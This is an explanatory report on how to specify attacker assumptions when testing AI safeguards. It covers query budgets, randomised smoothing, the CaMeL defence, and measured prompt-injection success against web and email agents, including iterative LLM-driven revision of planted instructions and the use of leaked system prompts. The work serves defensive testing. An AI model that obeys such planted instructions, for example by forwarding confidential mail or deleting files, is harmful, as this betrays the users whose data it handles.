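If a system allows 1,024 failures and accepts a risk of about one in a million, the tag needs at least 30 bits. The standard advises against tags shorter than 64 bits unless the system sufficiently limits failures, and the limit applies to the total across all devices that use the key. If 1,000 devices shared a key and each allowed 1,024 failures, the risk with a 30-bit tag would rise to about one in 1,000. An AI provider has the same problem if it counts flags separately for each account and an attacker has 1,000 accounts.

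Counting failures correctly matters less when tags are longer. NIST (2024) decided to drop tags shorter than 96 bits from its standard for another encryption mode, GCM. A public consultation on the revision was open until 31 July 2026.

How well a limit on guesses protects a password depends heavily on where the attacker can make them. The current US rule, in NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), requires a service to disable a password after at most 100 consecutive failures on an account. Agencies may set a lower limit. NIST chose 100 as a compromise between the chance of a correct guess and the trouble of recovering a locked account. An attacker with 100 guesses at a random six-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

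The rule limits consecutive failures, not total guesses. NIST recommends that a service reset the count when the owner logs in. An attacker who stops at 99 failures between logins could make about 36,000 guesses a year at the password of someone who logs in daily, unless other defences prevent it. The cap also applies to each account separately, so an attacker can try one common password on a million accounts without reaching it. Services must therefore also reject common passwords when users choose them.

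If an attacker steals the file of stored passwords, the cap no longer applies. A well-run service stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The thief can guess a password, compute its hash and compare it with the stolen one, without sending the service any queries. A password of eight random lower-case letters has about 209 billion possibilities, so 100 online guesses would succeed about one time in two billion. A thief who has the hash and makes a billion guesses a second can try every possibility in about three and a half minutes.

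NIST therefore requires hashes that are deliberately slow to compute. If the thief can make only 10,000 guesses a second, the same search takes 242 days. NIST also recommends adding a step that uses a secret key, which the service stores separately. Without that key, the thief can't check guesses offline.

A company that hosts a model can limit how often an attacker queries it, but an attacker who has downloaded the model, or has a good copy of it, can test attacks without that limit.

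### What carries over to learned systems

These bounds are possible because a failed guess reveals very little. A wrong tag rules out one possibility in 4.3 billion and gives no hint about the others. If a cash machine instead showed which digits of a PIN were correct, a thief would need at most ten guesses, since trying 0000, 1111 and so on would reveal every digit. Many AI systems give feedback of this kind, through scores, partial answers or comparisons between two inputs.

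A designer can also calculate the chance of guessing a tag before anyone attacks, because the key is random. If each attempt has at most a chance p of succeeding, whatever the attacker has learned from earlier attempts, then the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is at most k · p. With p at 0.1% and a cap of ten attempts, the limit would be 1%. But nobody knows how to prove such a p for a large language model. A measured success rate isn't a substitute, because a better attacker may have a much higher one, as Gray Swan's two coding attackers did. A system can also satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle by keeping only a key secret, but a developer can't routinely replace a model's weaknesses the way one replaces a key.

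A randomised defence with a proven failure rate may lose its guarantee when inputs depend on earlier outputs. Suppose a filter checks for 100 secret phrases, chosen once at random from a list of 1,000 suspicious ones. An attacker needs to get a text containing 100 of the 1,000 phrases past it. A text written before the attacker sees any of the filter's outputs succeeds about one time in 68,000, so the chance that any of 1,000 such texts succeeds is at most 1.5%.

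Now suppose the attacker can see whether the filter blocks each text. They can send the 1,000 phrases one at a time, learn which 100 it checks, and write a text that avoids them, so query 1,001 is certain to succeed. The original calculation assumed that the text was independent of the filter's secret choice, but this text depends on what the attacker learned about that choice from earlier queries.

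The remedy is to make a new random choice for every query, as it is for the random vectors that some image defences add to their outputs. The limit of 1.5% for 1,000 texts would then hold for adaptive attackers too. Real models are rarely this simple, because most of what an attacker learns about them remains true for the next query.

### Proofs about attackers with few queries

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, by Głuch and Urbanke, gives proofs of this kind for some simple classifiers. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the learning algorithm, the data distribution and the correct labels, but not the training examples or any random choices made in training. They can ask for the classifier's labels on q inputs, using earlier answers to choose each input. They must then choose a small change for every possible input without further feedback. So q limits only the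 practice queries made before any live attempt.

The query complexity is the smallest q with which some attacker can, for at least 99% of training sets, cause at least half the errors that an attacker with full knowledge could cause. The main proof counts the possible answers. After q yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^q different sequences, so the attacker ends up with one of at most 2^q plans. If no plan works against more than a share s of the classifiers that training could have produced, all of them together work against at most 2^q · s. Success at least 99% of the time therefore requires

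q ≥ log₂(0.99/s).

If s is one in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. This guarantee is weak unless s is extremely small, because the minimum number of queries grows only logarithmically as s shrinks. It would be weaker still if each answer were a score, because a score with eight bits of information could give the attacker as much information as eight labels.

The guarantee depends a good deal on how the classifier learns. In one example, the data lie on two parallel lines, one for each class, and a nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new point the label of the closest training example. Głuch and Urbanke proved that an attacker who wants to come within a certain fraction of the maximum damage, with a 90% chance of success, needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples, because each query reveals only the nearby part of the boundary. A classifier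 that separates the same data with a straight line gives far less protection, because two binary searches can locate the line regardless of the number of training examples.

The researchers also studied a simple neural network that has to tell two concentric spheres apart in d dimensions. They proved that the minimum number of queries grows in proportion to d, but only for a simplified model of the network's errors. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack, and they expect about d² queries to be enough.

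Another of their theorems gives more accurate classifiers a stronger guarantee. Let δ be the ordinary error rate and η the share of inputs that an attacker with full knowledge could cause to be misclassified. If the chance of an error at any single point near the data is at most C · δ, the attacker needs at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)) queries. In an earlier experiment with the spheres, a network had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, yet small changes could make it misclassify half of all inputs. With C = 1, the formula guarantees that an attacker needs at least about 64 queries, which is fewer than HopSkipJump sends in its first cycle.

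A general defence in the same paper has a similar problem. It adds randomness to any classifier, at most doubles its error rate, and resists a number of queries proportional to

ε/(√d · ε′),

where ε is the distance between the classes and ε′ the size of the permitted change. For a photograph with 150,528 numbers, √d is 388. Ignoring constants, a guarantee against 1,000 queries would cover only changes 388,000 times smaller than the distance between the classes. These results prove that a query limit can protect a classifier that full access would break, but the guarantees are far too small for the attacks that providers actually face.

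A query limit also hinders testers. In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) ask when an outsider who sees only a classifier's labels can estimate the share of inputs that it gets wrong or whose label a permitted change could flip. They require the estimate to be accurate for every data distribution and every classifier of a given type.

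Suppose a classifier divides a plane with a straight line. If the permitted changes form a diamond around each input, the tester only has to query the input and the four corners, because a line that cuts the diamond puts at least one corner on the other side. The number of queries needed for an error of at most e is then proportional to 1/e². If the permitted changes form a circle, no finite number of queries is enough, because the line can always cut off a thin sliver between two of the points tested.

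The tester can solve this by accepting some imprecision about the size of the circle. A polygon with 23 corners fits between a circle and one that is 1% larger, so 23 queries per input are enough to tell whether a line comes too close. But this method still fails for some simple classifiers. If a classifier gives one secret point a different label from all the others, the tester may never find that point, and can't rule out that it lies within reach of an input.

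Ashtiani and colleagues also consider an attacker who finds an adversarial example for every input that has one, queries only permitted changes, and needs at most a fixed number of queries per input. They prove that if such an attacker exists for a type of classifier, a learner can find a robust one from a modest number of examples. The proof assumes that a perfectly robust classifier of that type exists and that the type meets a technical condition about compressing its training data. So where robust learning takes far more examples than ordinary learning, no such attacker can exist. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign about attackers with limited queries, but the theorem doesn't rule out an attacker who finds 90% of the adversarial examples.

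### Randomised smoothing

Some guarantees hold for any number of queries because they show that there is no successful attack to find. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives one for image classifiers. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label.

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all noisy copies, more than half, gets the label "dog". If an attacker moves the original image by an ℓ2 distance r, the noisy copies move with it, but the two clouds of copies still overlap. In the worst case, the share labelled "dog" falls to

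Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This stays above one half as long as

r < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the label can't change within a distance of 0.58, even if an attacker knows the weights and sends a billion queries.

In practice, the provider can't classify infinitely many copies and has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee again depends slightly on the number of queries. If each prediction has a 0.1% chance of a sampling error, an attacker who submits the same image 1,000 times may well see one. The provider can make such errors much rarer, since the number of copies needed grows only logarithmically as the target error rate falls, but each copy requires another run of the classifier. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies to certify each image.

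The noise also makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of images correctly, and 49% were both correct and certified to a distance of 0.5. With σ = 1, which allows larger certified distances, it labelled only 44% correctly. A distance of 0.5 is also very small. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it changes each colour value by about a third of a brightness level. HopSkipJump's median distance after 20,000 queries against an ordinary classifier was 0.84, which is outside the certified range.

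The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, such as visible rectangles, or images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. It is also hard to extend to jailbreaks. An attacker can rewrite a whole request while keeping its meaning, so there is no obvious small distance within which a developer could promise the same answer.

### CaMeL

A designer can limit what an attack on an agent can do even if the model can still be fooled. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle in a system called CaMeL, which divides the agent's work into three parts.

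1. One language model sees the user's request but no untrusted text. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and in what order.
2. A second model reads emails, web pages and files and extracts the information that the program asks for. It can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It records where every piece of information came from and who may see it, and checks a set of security policies before each use of a tool.

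Suppose a user asks the agent to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. If an attacker plants an instruction in the notes telling the agent to delete files, it has no effect because the program contains no step that deletes files. The attacker could still replace Bob's address with their own. But the software records that the address came from the notes, and a policy can block the message or ask the user first if that address isn't permitted to receive the document.

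CaMeL, like other agents that plan before they read untrusted text, keeps to its plan no matter how often an attacker revises the planted text. This guarantee holds even if the model that reads the text follows every injection in it, but it requires correct software, correct policies and a trustworthy user request.

On AgentDojo, the simulated agent tasks that CAISI also used, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Somebody also has to write the policies, and strict ones interrupt users with requests for approval. People often approve such requests without much thought, as Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers showed.

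If a user asks the agent to do whatever an email requests, the email has to influence the plan, and the developer must either refuse the task or give up part of the guarantee. CaMeL also doesn't stop an attacker from corrupting a text answer. A planted text can still make the second model summarise a bad review as a good one, and more attempts may help the attacker find wording that works. The attacker can likewise corrupt a value if the policy permits the result. In the refund dispute described earlier, a rule capping refunds at the amount in the platform's records would stop the buyer from getting $1,074.99, but a rule that only checks who receives the money wouldn't.

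Information can also leak through what the program does. If a program contacts an outside server only when a private value meets some condition, the server's operator learns one bit from each run. Extracting a random 20-bit secret with certainty would take at least 20 runs, so a limit on the number of runs would again provide some protection against this kind of leak.

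## Which assumptions fit which deployments, and how should a test state them?

What an attacker can see and how often they can try depends mostly on how a company has deployed its system. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who build AI systems what outsiders could do with them. In 32.8% of cases outsiders could send inputs and see the outputs, and in 25.1% they had no access at all. In another 7.4% they could send inputs but not see the outputs. Outsiders had the access needed for a white-box attack on the finished model in only 4.1% of cases.

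Limits on queries tended to be either very strict or absent. Outsiders could send no queries in 36.5% of cases, fewer than 100 in 15.5%, and as many as they liked in 15.6%. Only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of the 11 black-box attacks in the comparison needed. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume budgets that are uncommon in practice. The mismatch is smaller than the 4.8% figure implies, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows more, and about 24% of respondents allowed over 1,000. The survey also excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about chatbots or agents.

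The table lists suggested starting assumptions for six kinds of deployment. The numbers are rough judgements, and testers with better information should replace them.

| Deployment | Attacker knows | Attacker sees | Practice queries | Live attempts | Cost of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Everything, including the weights | Gradients and all outputs | As many as their computers can run | Unlimited on their own copy | None |
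| Public chatbot or API | The model's usual behaviour, often its instructions | Text, notices of blocking, sometimes token probabilities | Hundreds for one person, hundreds of thousands for a large organisation | The same queries | A new account |
| Model limited to vetted users | What the provider publishes | Text and notices of blocking | Few, unless a similar model is public | The same queries | Access that is hard to regain |
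| Widely sold agent that reads email or the web | The product, but not the victim's data | Everything on their own copy, usually nothing from the victim | Hundreds to thousands | One or a few per victim, with many victims | Little per message, or an account used for practice |
| Private company agent | Perhaps the underlying model | Usually nothing | Many, on a rough imitation | One to ten | A blocked sender and a warned victim |
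| Content filter on a platform | Published rules and general experience | Whether a post stays up, often after a delay | Tens to thousands, over several accounts | Many | Suspended accounts |

A developer who releases a model's weights can no longer limit how much an attacker practises, restrict the feedback the attacker gets, or detect the attempts. A tester should therefore run gradient attacks on the model and report how much computation they took. An attacker can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals, so a low jailbreak rate on the original gives only limited reassurance. If a company builds a product on an open-weight model, the attacker can use gradients while practising on the downloaded weights, but live attempts still have to go through the product and its filters.

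No single budget fits every attacker on a public chatbot. A person with one account might manage a few hundred suspicious queries before a ban, while an organisation can send millions of harmless-looking ones, as happened in the copying campaigns. A tester should report results for both a small and a large budget, and include the number of flagged queries with each result, since bans usually result from flags.

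When a model is available only to vetted users, a small query budget is realistic only as long as the vetting works. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* distinguishes access safeguards, which keep attackers out of a system, from system safeguards, which stop somebody who has access from getting harmful behaviour. The two are worth testing separately. An attacker with a stolen account risks somebody else's identity, so they may query freely until the owner or the provider notices. A test could use a low budget of ten queries for a customer who wants to keep their access, and a high budget of several thousand for an attacker using a stolen account.

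The maker of a widely sold agent has to assume that attackers can buy it. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that planted instructions may influence Google's office assistant even without direct input from the user. Gavish describes this as a continuing problem, not one that a company can "solve" once. The attacker's main advantage is being able to practice on the agent in private, which a test with a fixed list of texts would miss.

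Attackers can't buy a company's private agent, and they may not know its tools or instructions. They can build an imitation from a likely model and common tools, but they won't know how closely it matches the real one. Former employees and suppliers may know a lot more, so the high setting for these agents should grant full knowledge of the instructions and tools but no feedback from live attempts.

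Platforms often hide what their filters do. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, the first of which are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on repeated queries. The result combines several layers and arrives after a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell which change to a post made a difference. Systems that detect intruders on a company's network reveal even less, since nobody designs them for outsiders to query, as *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out. A realistic test of a platform's filter might let the attacker submit 100 posts and learn a day later how many survived.

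### Practising on a bought copy

In each of Nasr and colleagues' three settings (white-box, black-box with scores, and black-box with text only), the attacker gets the same kind of feedback throughout. For someone attacking a widely sold email agent, feedback changes between practice and the live attempt. They can subscribe to the product, fill an account with invented mail, and test hundreds of versions of an attack while watching every tool call, which the text-only setting wouldn't let them see. They then send the best version to a stranger and hear nothing back, so at that stage they see less than the text-only setting assumes.

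In the notation used earlier, *Q* might be 500 and *k* is 1. *F* and *A* each need two values, because the attacker sees the agent's actions and can revise the text after each one while practising, but sees nothing and can't revise in the live attempt. A specification that gives only one value for feedback will be wrong about one of these stages.

How much the practice helps depends on how closely the copy matches the victim's system. Let c be a configuration that a victim might have, w(c) the share of victims who have it, and s(x, c) the chance that text x works against it. If the agent reads the text, one live attempt on a randomly chosen victim succeeds with probability

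Σ w(c) · s(x, c),

where the sum runs over all the configurations. Suppose one text works 90% of the time on the product's default settings, which 30% of customers keep, and never on any others. Another text works 40% of the time on every configuration. On a default copy, the specialised text looks more than twice as good, but it would succeed against only 27% of victims, compared with 40% for the general one. An attacker who practised on several differently configured copies would discover this. A tester should therefore measure success on configurations that the simulated attacker hasn't practised on.

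Luck can also make practice look more valuable than it is. If an attacker tries 100 texts once each, and every text has a 5% chance of working, about five will succeed. Picking one of those five for the live attempt gains nothing, because it still has a 5% chance. Practice helps only if some texts are better than others and the attacker runs the promising ones often enough to find out which.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,024 tasks involving web pages with planted instructions, and allowed up to 64 attack attempts per task. After each failure, the researchers reset the agent, one language model examined what the agent had done, and another revised the planted instructions. The attacks succeeded on 30.66% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, on 65.23% against GPT-5.5, and on 78.81% to 95.41% against five other models.

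Because the search stopped at the first success, the percentages measure how often practice produced a text that worked at least once on the exact task and page the attacker had practised on. To learn how often the same text would work when sent once to a stranger's agent, a tester would have to rerun each successful text, unchanged, on agents with other tasks and settings.

### Private configurations and leaked prompts

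A copy of the victim's agent is a poor predictor of whether an attack will work when the attack depends on something the attacker can't reproduce. A text that tells the agent to use a particular tool will fail if the victim's agent doesn't have that tool. The victim may require approval for outgoing messages, or may have told the agent never to act on email from outside the company. The inbox's contents also matter, because an invoice that looks routine to one business may look absurd to another.

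Less obvious settings, such as page format, can also change the result. Chen and colleagues gave models the same web pages in several formats and asked them to find the planted instructions. In Markdown, a simplified text format, detection rates fell by about 14 to 16 percentage points for some kinds of attack, such as false claims about which tools are available, but by only about four points for the familiar command to ignore previous instructions. An attacker whose copy of the system converts pages differently from the victim's may therefore choose the wrong kind of attack.

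An imperfect copy can still be useful, as Hou and colleagues found when their attacker practised against the wrong defence. Keeping a configuration private protects best against attacks that rely on its details, and much less against attacks that exploit a weakness in the underlying model.

Leaked system prompts reduce this protection further. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in 2023 people extracted the full instructions of Microsoft's Bing Chat, including its codename "Sydney", and those of Snapchat's My AI. Anthropic doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing its system prompt and points out that it publishes such prompts itself. With the real instructions and tool descriptions, an attacker can turn a rough imitation of the target system into a close copy. But the leak doesn't reveal the victim's mail or whether a live attempt worked.

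Carlini and colleagues give two conditions for treating something as secret in a threat model. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to learn anything about it by querying the system. A system prompt usually fails the second condition if outsiders can talk to the agent. It may also fail the first, because although a company can reword its instructions in an afternoon, the leaked version remains useful to an attacker if the agent keeps the same tools and rules.

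The software could draw a random marker for each email to show the model where untrusted text begins. This marker could meet both conditions, because learning an old one wouldn't help an attacker with the next email. The model might obey a planted instruction despite the marker. A tester can reasonably treat a private agent's instructions as unknown in the low setting, but should assume they have leaked in the high setting.

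### What real attackers have done

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, for attacks that used adversarial examples or gradients, and found none. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing sites. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that attackers had known for decades.

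The absence of reported gradient attacks is weak evidence that nobody uses them, since a victim would usually see only an ordinary mistake by the classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". They have stronger evidence that simple methods often work well enough that attackers need nothing else. They think this helps explain why security teams have given low priority to defences against adversarial examples.

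A contest from 2021 also shows how poorly a query count can measure effort. Entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their expertise. An attacker in a hurry might prefer the third-place method. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning at four leading security conferences. Three of the papers gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort.

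Newer evidence comes mostly from prompt injections, and much of it also shows attackers using simple methods. Khodayari and colleagues traced 80.6% of the injections in their largest web collection to site operators and only 1.8% to user comments and other user posts, so most of the people who wrote them controlled the whole page. In the full collection, 99% of the texts were direct instructions to the model to abandon its task, the approach that filters are most likely to recognise. SecurityWeek reports that Google's separate search found some texts meant to make an AI system delete all the files on a user's computer, but that the researchers thought they were unlikely to succeed.

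*BrowseSafe++* provides a more recent sample, from pages that a commercial browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. Chen and colleagues started with about 1.09 million distinct pages that automated checks had marked as suspicious. Three language models voted on each page twice, and 58,036 pages (5.3%) received at least four of the six votes. In about a quarter of the final benchmark, the injection and the page are in different languages, usually with an English injection on a non-English page. This suggests that many people who write injections reuse a standard text without adapting it.

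When replayed word for word, these injections succeeded on only 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. These rates probably underestimate the success of injections in general, because the collection included only texts that automated checks and then language models recognised as attacks, so the least conspicuous injections would be missing. However, in 74.15% of the cases in which a model followed an injection, the same model had identified it as an attack when asked separately.

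### Will future attackers stay this simple?

People who favour stronger test attackers can reply that all this evidence describes the past. Attackers may have relied on old tricks because searching for better ones took expertise, and language models can now do the searching. Chen and colleagues started their search from the same simple texts found on real websites and used language models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, to rewrite them.

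Their results also show that revision mattered, at least against some models. The original texts succeeded on 0.49% of tasks against GPT-5.5. If each of 64 attempts had that same chance on every task, at least one would succeed on about 27% of tasks. If the chance varied between tasks, this figure could only be lower. Repetition alone should therefore succeed on at most 27% of tasks, but the search succeeded on 65.23%. The 0.49% rests on only five successes, but doubling it would raise the limit only to 47%. For the open model Kimi K2, the limit is 32%, and the search reached 95.41%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the limit is 73%, well above the measured 30.66%, so these totals can't separate the effect of revision from that of repetition.

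However, attackers may not bother to run such a search. The models it used were already available when many of the injections in *BrowseSafe++* appeared, yet most of those injections were crude. A search requires a good copy of the target and a way to check for success. Chen and colleagues also gave theirs the exact task, which an attacker usually wouldn't know. Their search was less successful at the most harmful goals. Against GPT-5.5, it succeeded on 81.43% of tasks where it only had to change the agent's answer, but on 28.52% where it had to make the agent change something else, such as a file or a message.

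Evidence on past attackers is a good basis for a low setting but a poor basis for a high one. A product launched today may stay in use for years, and in a few weeks one programmer can package an automated search that thousands of less skilled people can use. A developer who tests only against methods already in use probably won't learn about a better one until it has harmed people.

### What existing guidance asks testers to disclose

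The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues is still the most detailed guidance considered here. They ask researchers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and to report every attack setting and how well the system works when nobody is attacking it. If a defence is meant to provide security, they say, the threat model should realistically describe some attacker.

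Two further checklist items concern budgets: researchers should plot success against the number of iterations, and should check that doubling this number doesn't raise success any further. An iteration can take many queries, but the same principle applies to query budgets. If success is still rising when the budget runs out, the result reflects the budget as much as the defence. The checklist has no item for separating practice from live attempts, or for the consequences of detection. These omissions are understandable for white-box attacks on image classifiers, where neither matters much.

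Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence, and consider resisting them a bare minimum. Apruzzese and colleagues think defences against attackers with limited knowledge have some value, because such attackers are more common. The two positions are easier to reconcile if a tester reports results for both informed and limited-knowledge attackers and makes a separate claim about each.

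NIST's report AI 100-2 (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. In slides about this taxonomy, Vassilev, one of its authors, lists query access as a capability, along with control over the training data, the model or the source code. These shared terms help two testers recognise that they mean the same kind of attacker. But the terms don't specify a number of queries, so a tester still has to add one.

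The AI Security Institute's principles start from the claim a developer wants to make. The developer should turn a rule such as "users may not carry out cyberattacks" into a requirement for the safeguards, preferably naming the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions. It should then describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and explain why all this is sufficient. The institute suggests having outsiders run the tests or review the evidence. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example that uses the results of test attacks to model how far safeguards slow attackers down. Such a model requires data on how much time and effort each success took, so a single success rate wouldn't be enough.

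Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, published in 2026, rates an attack that somebody has already found. The rating runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) and combines four scores:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond their existing tools,
- breadth, or how many different harmful tasks it works on,
- ease of weaponization, or how much effort and skill it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack, and
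- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The last two scores roughly separate the effort needed to find an attack from the effort needed to use it, which most success rates don't do. A jailbreak that took specialists months to find scores zero for discoverability, while one that is already public gets the highest score. The discoverability score can change quickly, because a single post can make a secret technique public, and a better automated search might find overnight a jailbreak that used to take months to find.

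Capability gain can also change over time. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. The jailbreak counts as severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but scores zero today, when every scanner detects it. Under the published scale, scorers don't have to report the number of queries, the feedback they returned or the accounts lost. Those details would make the scores for effort and discoverability easier to check.

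### A specification for an invented email agent

Suppose a company sells an email agent to small businesses. The agent reads all incoming mail, drafts replies, and can forward messages without asking. A filter checks each email before the agent reads it. Subscribers can see a log of the agent's actions, and a trial account accepts 200 emails a day. The company closes any account that receives ten flagged emails. The company wants to know how easily an outsider could get the agent to forward a confidential message to an outside address.

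| Parameter | Justification | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can change | Anyone can email a customer | The text of an email | The text and attachments |
| *D*, knowledge | Anyone can subscribe, and prompts leak | Public documentation | All instructions, tools and filter rules, but not the victim's mail |
| *F*, in practice | Subscribers see the log | The agent's actions | The agent's actions and each block by the filter |
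| *F*, live | Some customers let the agent answer strangers | Nothing | The agent's reply |
| *Q*, practice emails | Each trial account accepts 200 a day | 200, or one account for a day | 5,000, or ten accounts for two and a half days |
| *k*, live attempts | A customer may overlook one odd email but will probably notice many | One per inbox | Five per inbox |
| *A*, revision | The attacker can revise only after seeing a result | During practice only | During practice and between live attempts |
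| *C*, detection | Ten flagged emails close an account | Practice ends after ten flags | Practice ends after 100 flags, and each live email comes from a new address |

The limits on flags may matter more than the limits on emails. If the filter flags half of the practice emails, the attacker in the low setting loses the account after about 20 emails, not 200. The simulated attacker should know about the flag limit, because a real one would learn to avoid reaching it.

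The company creates 600 test inboxes with different mail, tools and customer instructions. The attacker practises on 300 of them and then sends live emails to the other 300. The whole search should run ten times from different starting points, because one text's results in 300 inboxes can't show how well the next text would do.

The tester also has to decide whether to reset the agent's memory between live emails. Chu describes attacks in which a document corrupts an agent's long-term memory and affects an unrelated session weeks later, and finds no benchmark that covers them. Resetting the memory before every live email makes the results easier to interpret but hides such attacks. In the high setting, the agent should therefore keep its memory between live emails and carry on with ordinary work for a few simulated weeks.

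The main result should be a curve showing how the share of the 300 unseen inboxes from which the agent forwards a confidential message changes with the number of practice emails (0, 200, 1,000 and 5,000). At zero, the attacker sends texts already in circulation. Each setting needs one curve with the filter and one without it. The high setting also needs separate curves for success on the first live email and success within five. Plotting all ten searches and their average would show whether the risk comes from many mediocre texts or one excellent one.

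The company should publish the number of flagged emails at each point, along with the share of ordinary mail that the filter blocks by mistake. That share can be large. In *BrowseSafe++*, GPT-6 Astra was the best general-purpose model at finding injections, but it still flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages. A business would soon switch off a filter that blocked that much of its ordinary email.

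The next table lists some possible results, all invented, and what the company could claim on the basis of each.

| Result | Claim it would permit |
|---|---|
| With no practice, none of ten known texts works on any of the 300 inboxes | Each of these texts would probably work on fewer than 1% of similar inboxes. This is no evidence about attackers who practise. |
| In the low setting, one email succeeds in one inbox in 300 on average | The risk to a customer from one such email is about 0.3%. A campaign against 10,000 inboxes would compromise about 33 on average. |
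| In the high setting, success rises from 2% to 20% between 1,000 and 5,000 practice emails | Practice makes this attacker much more dangerous, so closing practice accounts earlier should help. The test hasn't found the highest rate the attacker could reach. |
| Success levels off at 4% after 1,000 practice emails and is still 4% after 10,000 | More practice of the same kind is unlikely to help this attacker. A different method still might. |
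| With the filter, the attacker needs 5,000 practice emails to match what they achieve with 200 without it | The filter makes this attacker practise 25 times as much. It doesn't stop the attack. |
| In the high setting, none of the ten searches compromises any inbox | The agent withstood this attacker in every search. Up to 26% of further searches might still succeed. |

The 26% in the last row is the usual 95% upper limit after ten failed searches (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). The 300 inboxes don't reduce it, because they all receive texts from the same ten searches. To bring the limit down to 5%, the company would need about 60 searches without a success, which may be a better use of its testing budget than thousands more inboxes.

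Each claim also needs a date and the versions of the agent, the filter and the language model that wrote the attacks. The company should repeat the test when any of these versions changes or when someone publishes a better attack.
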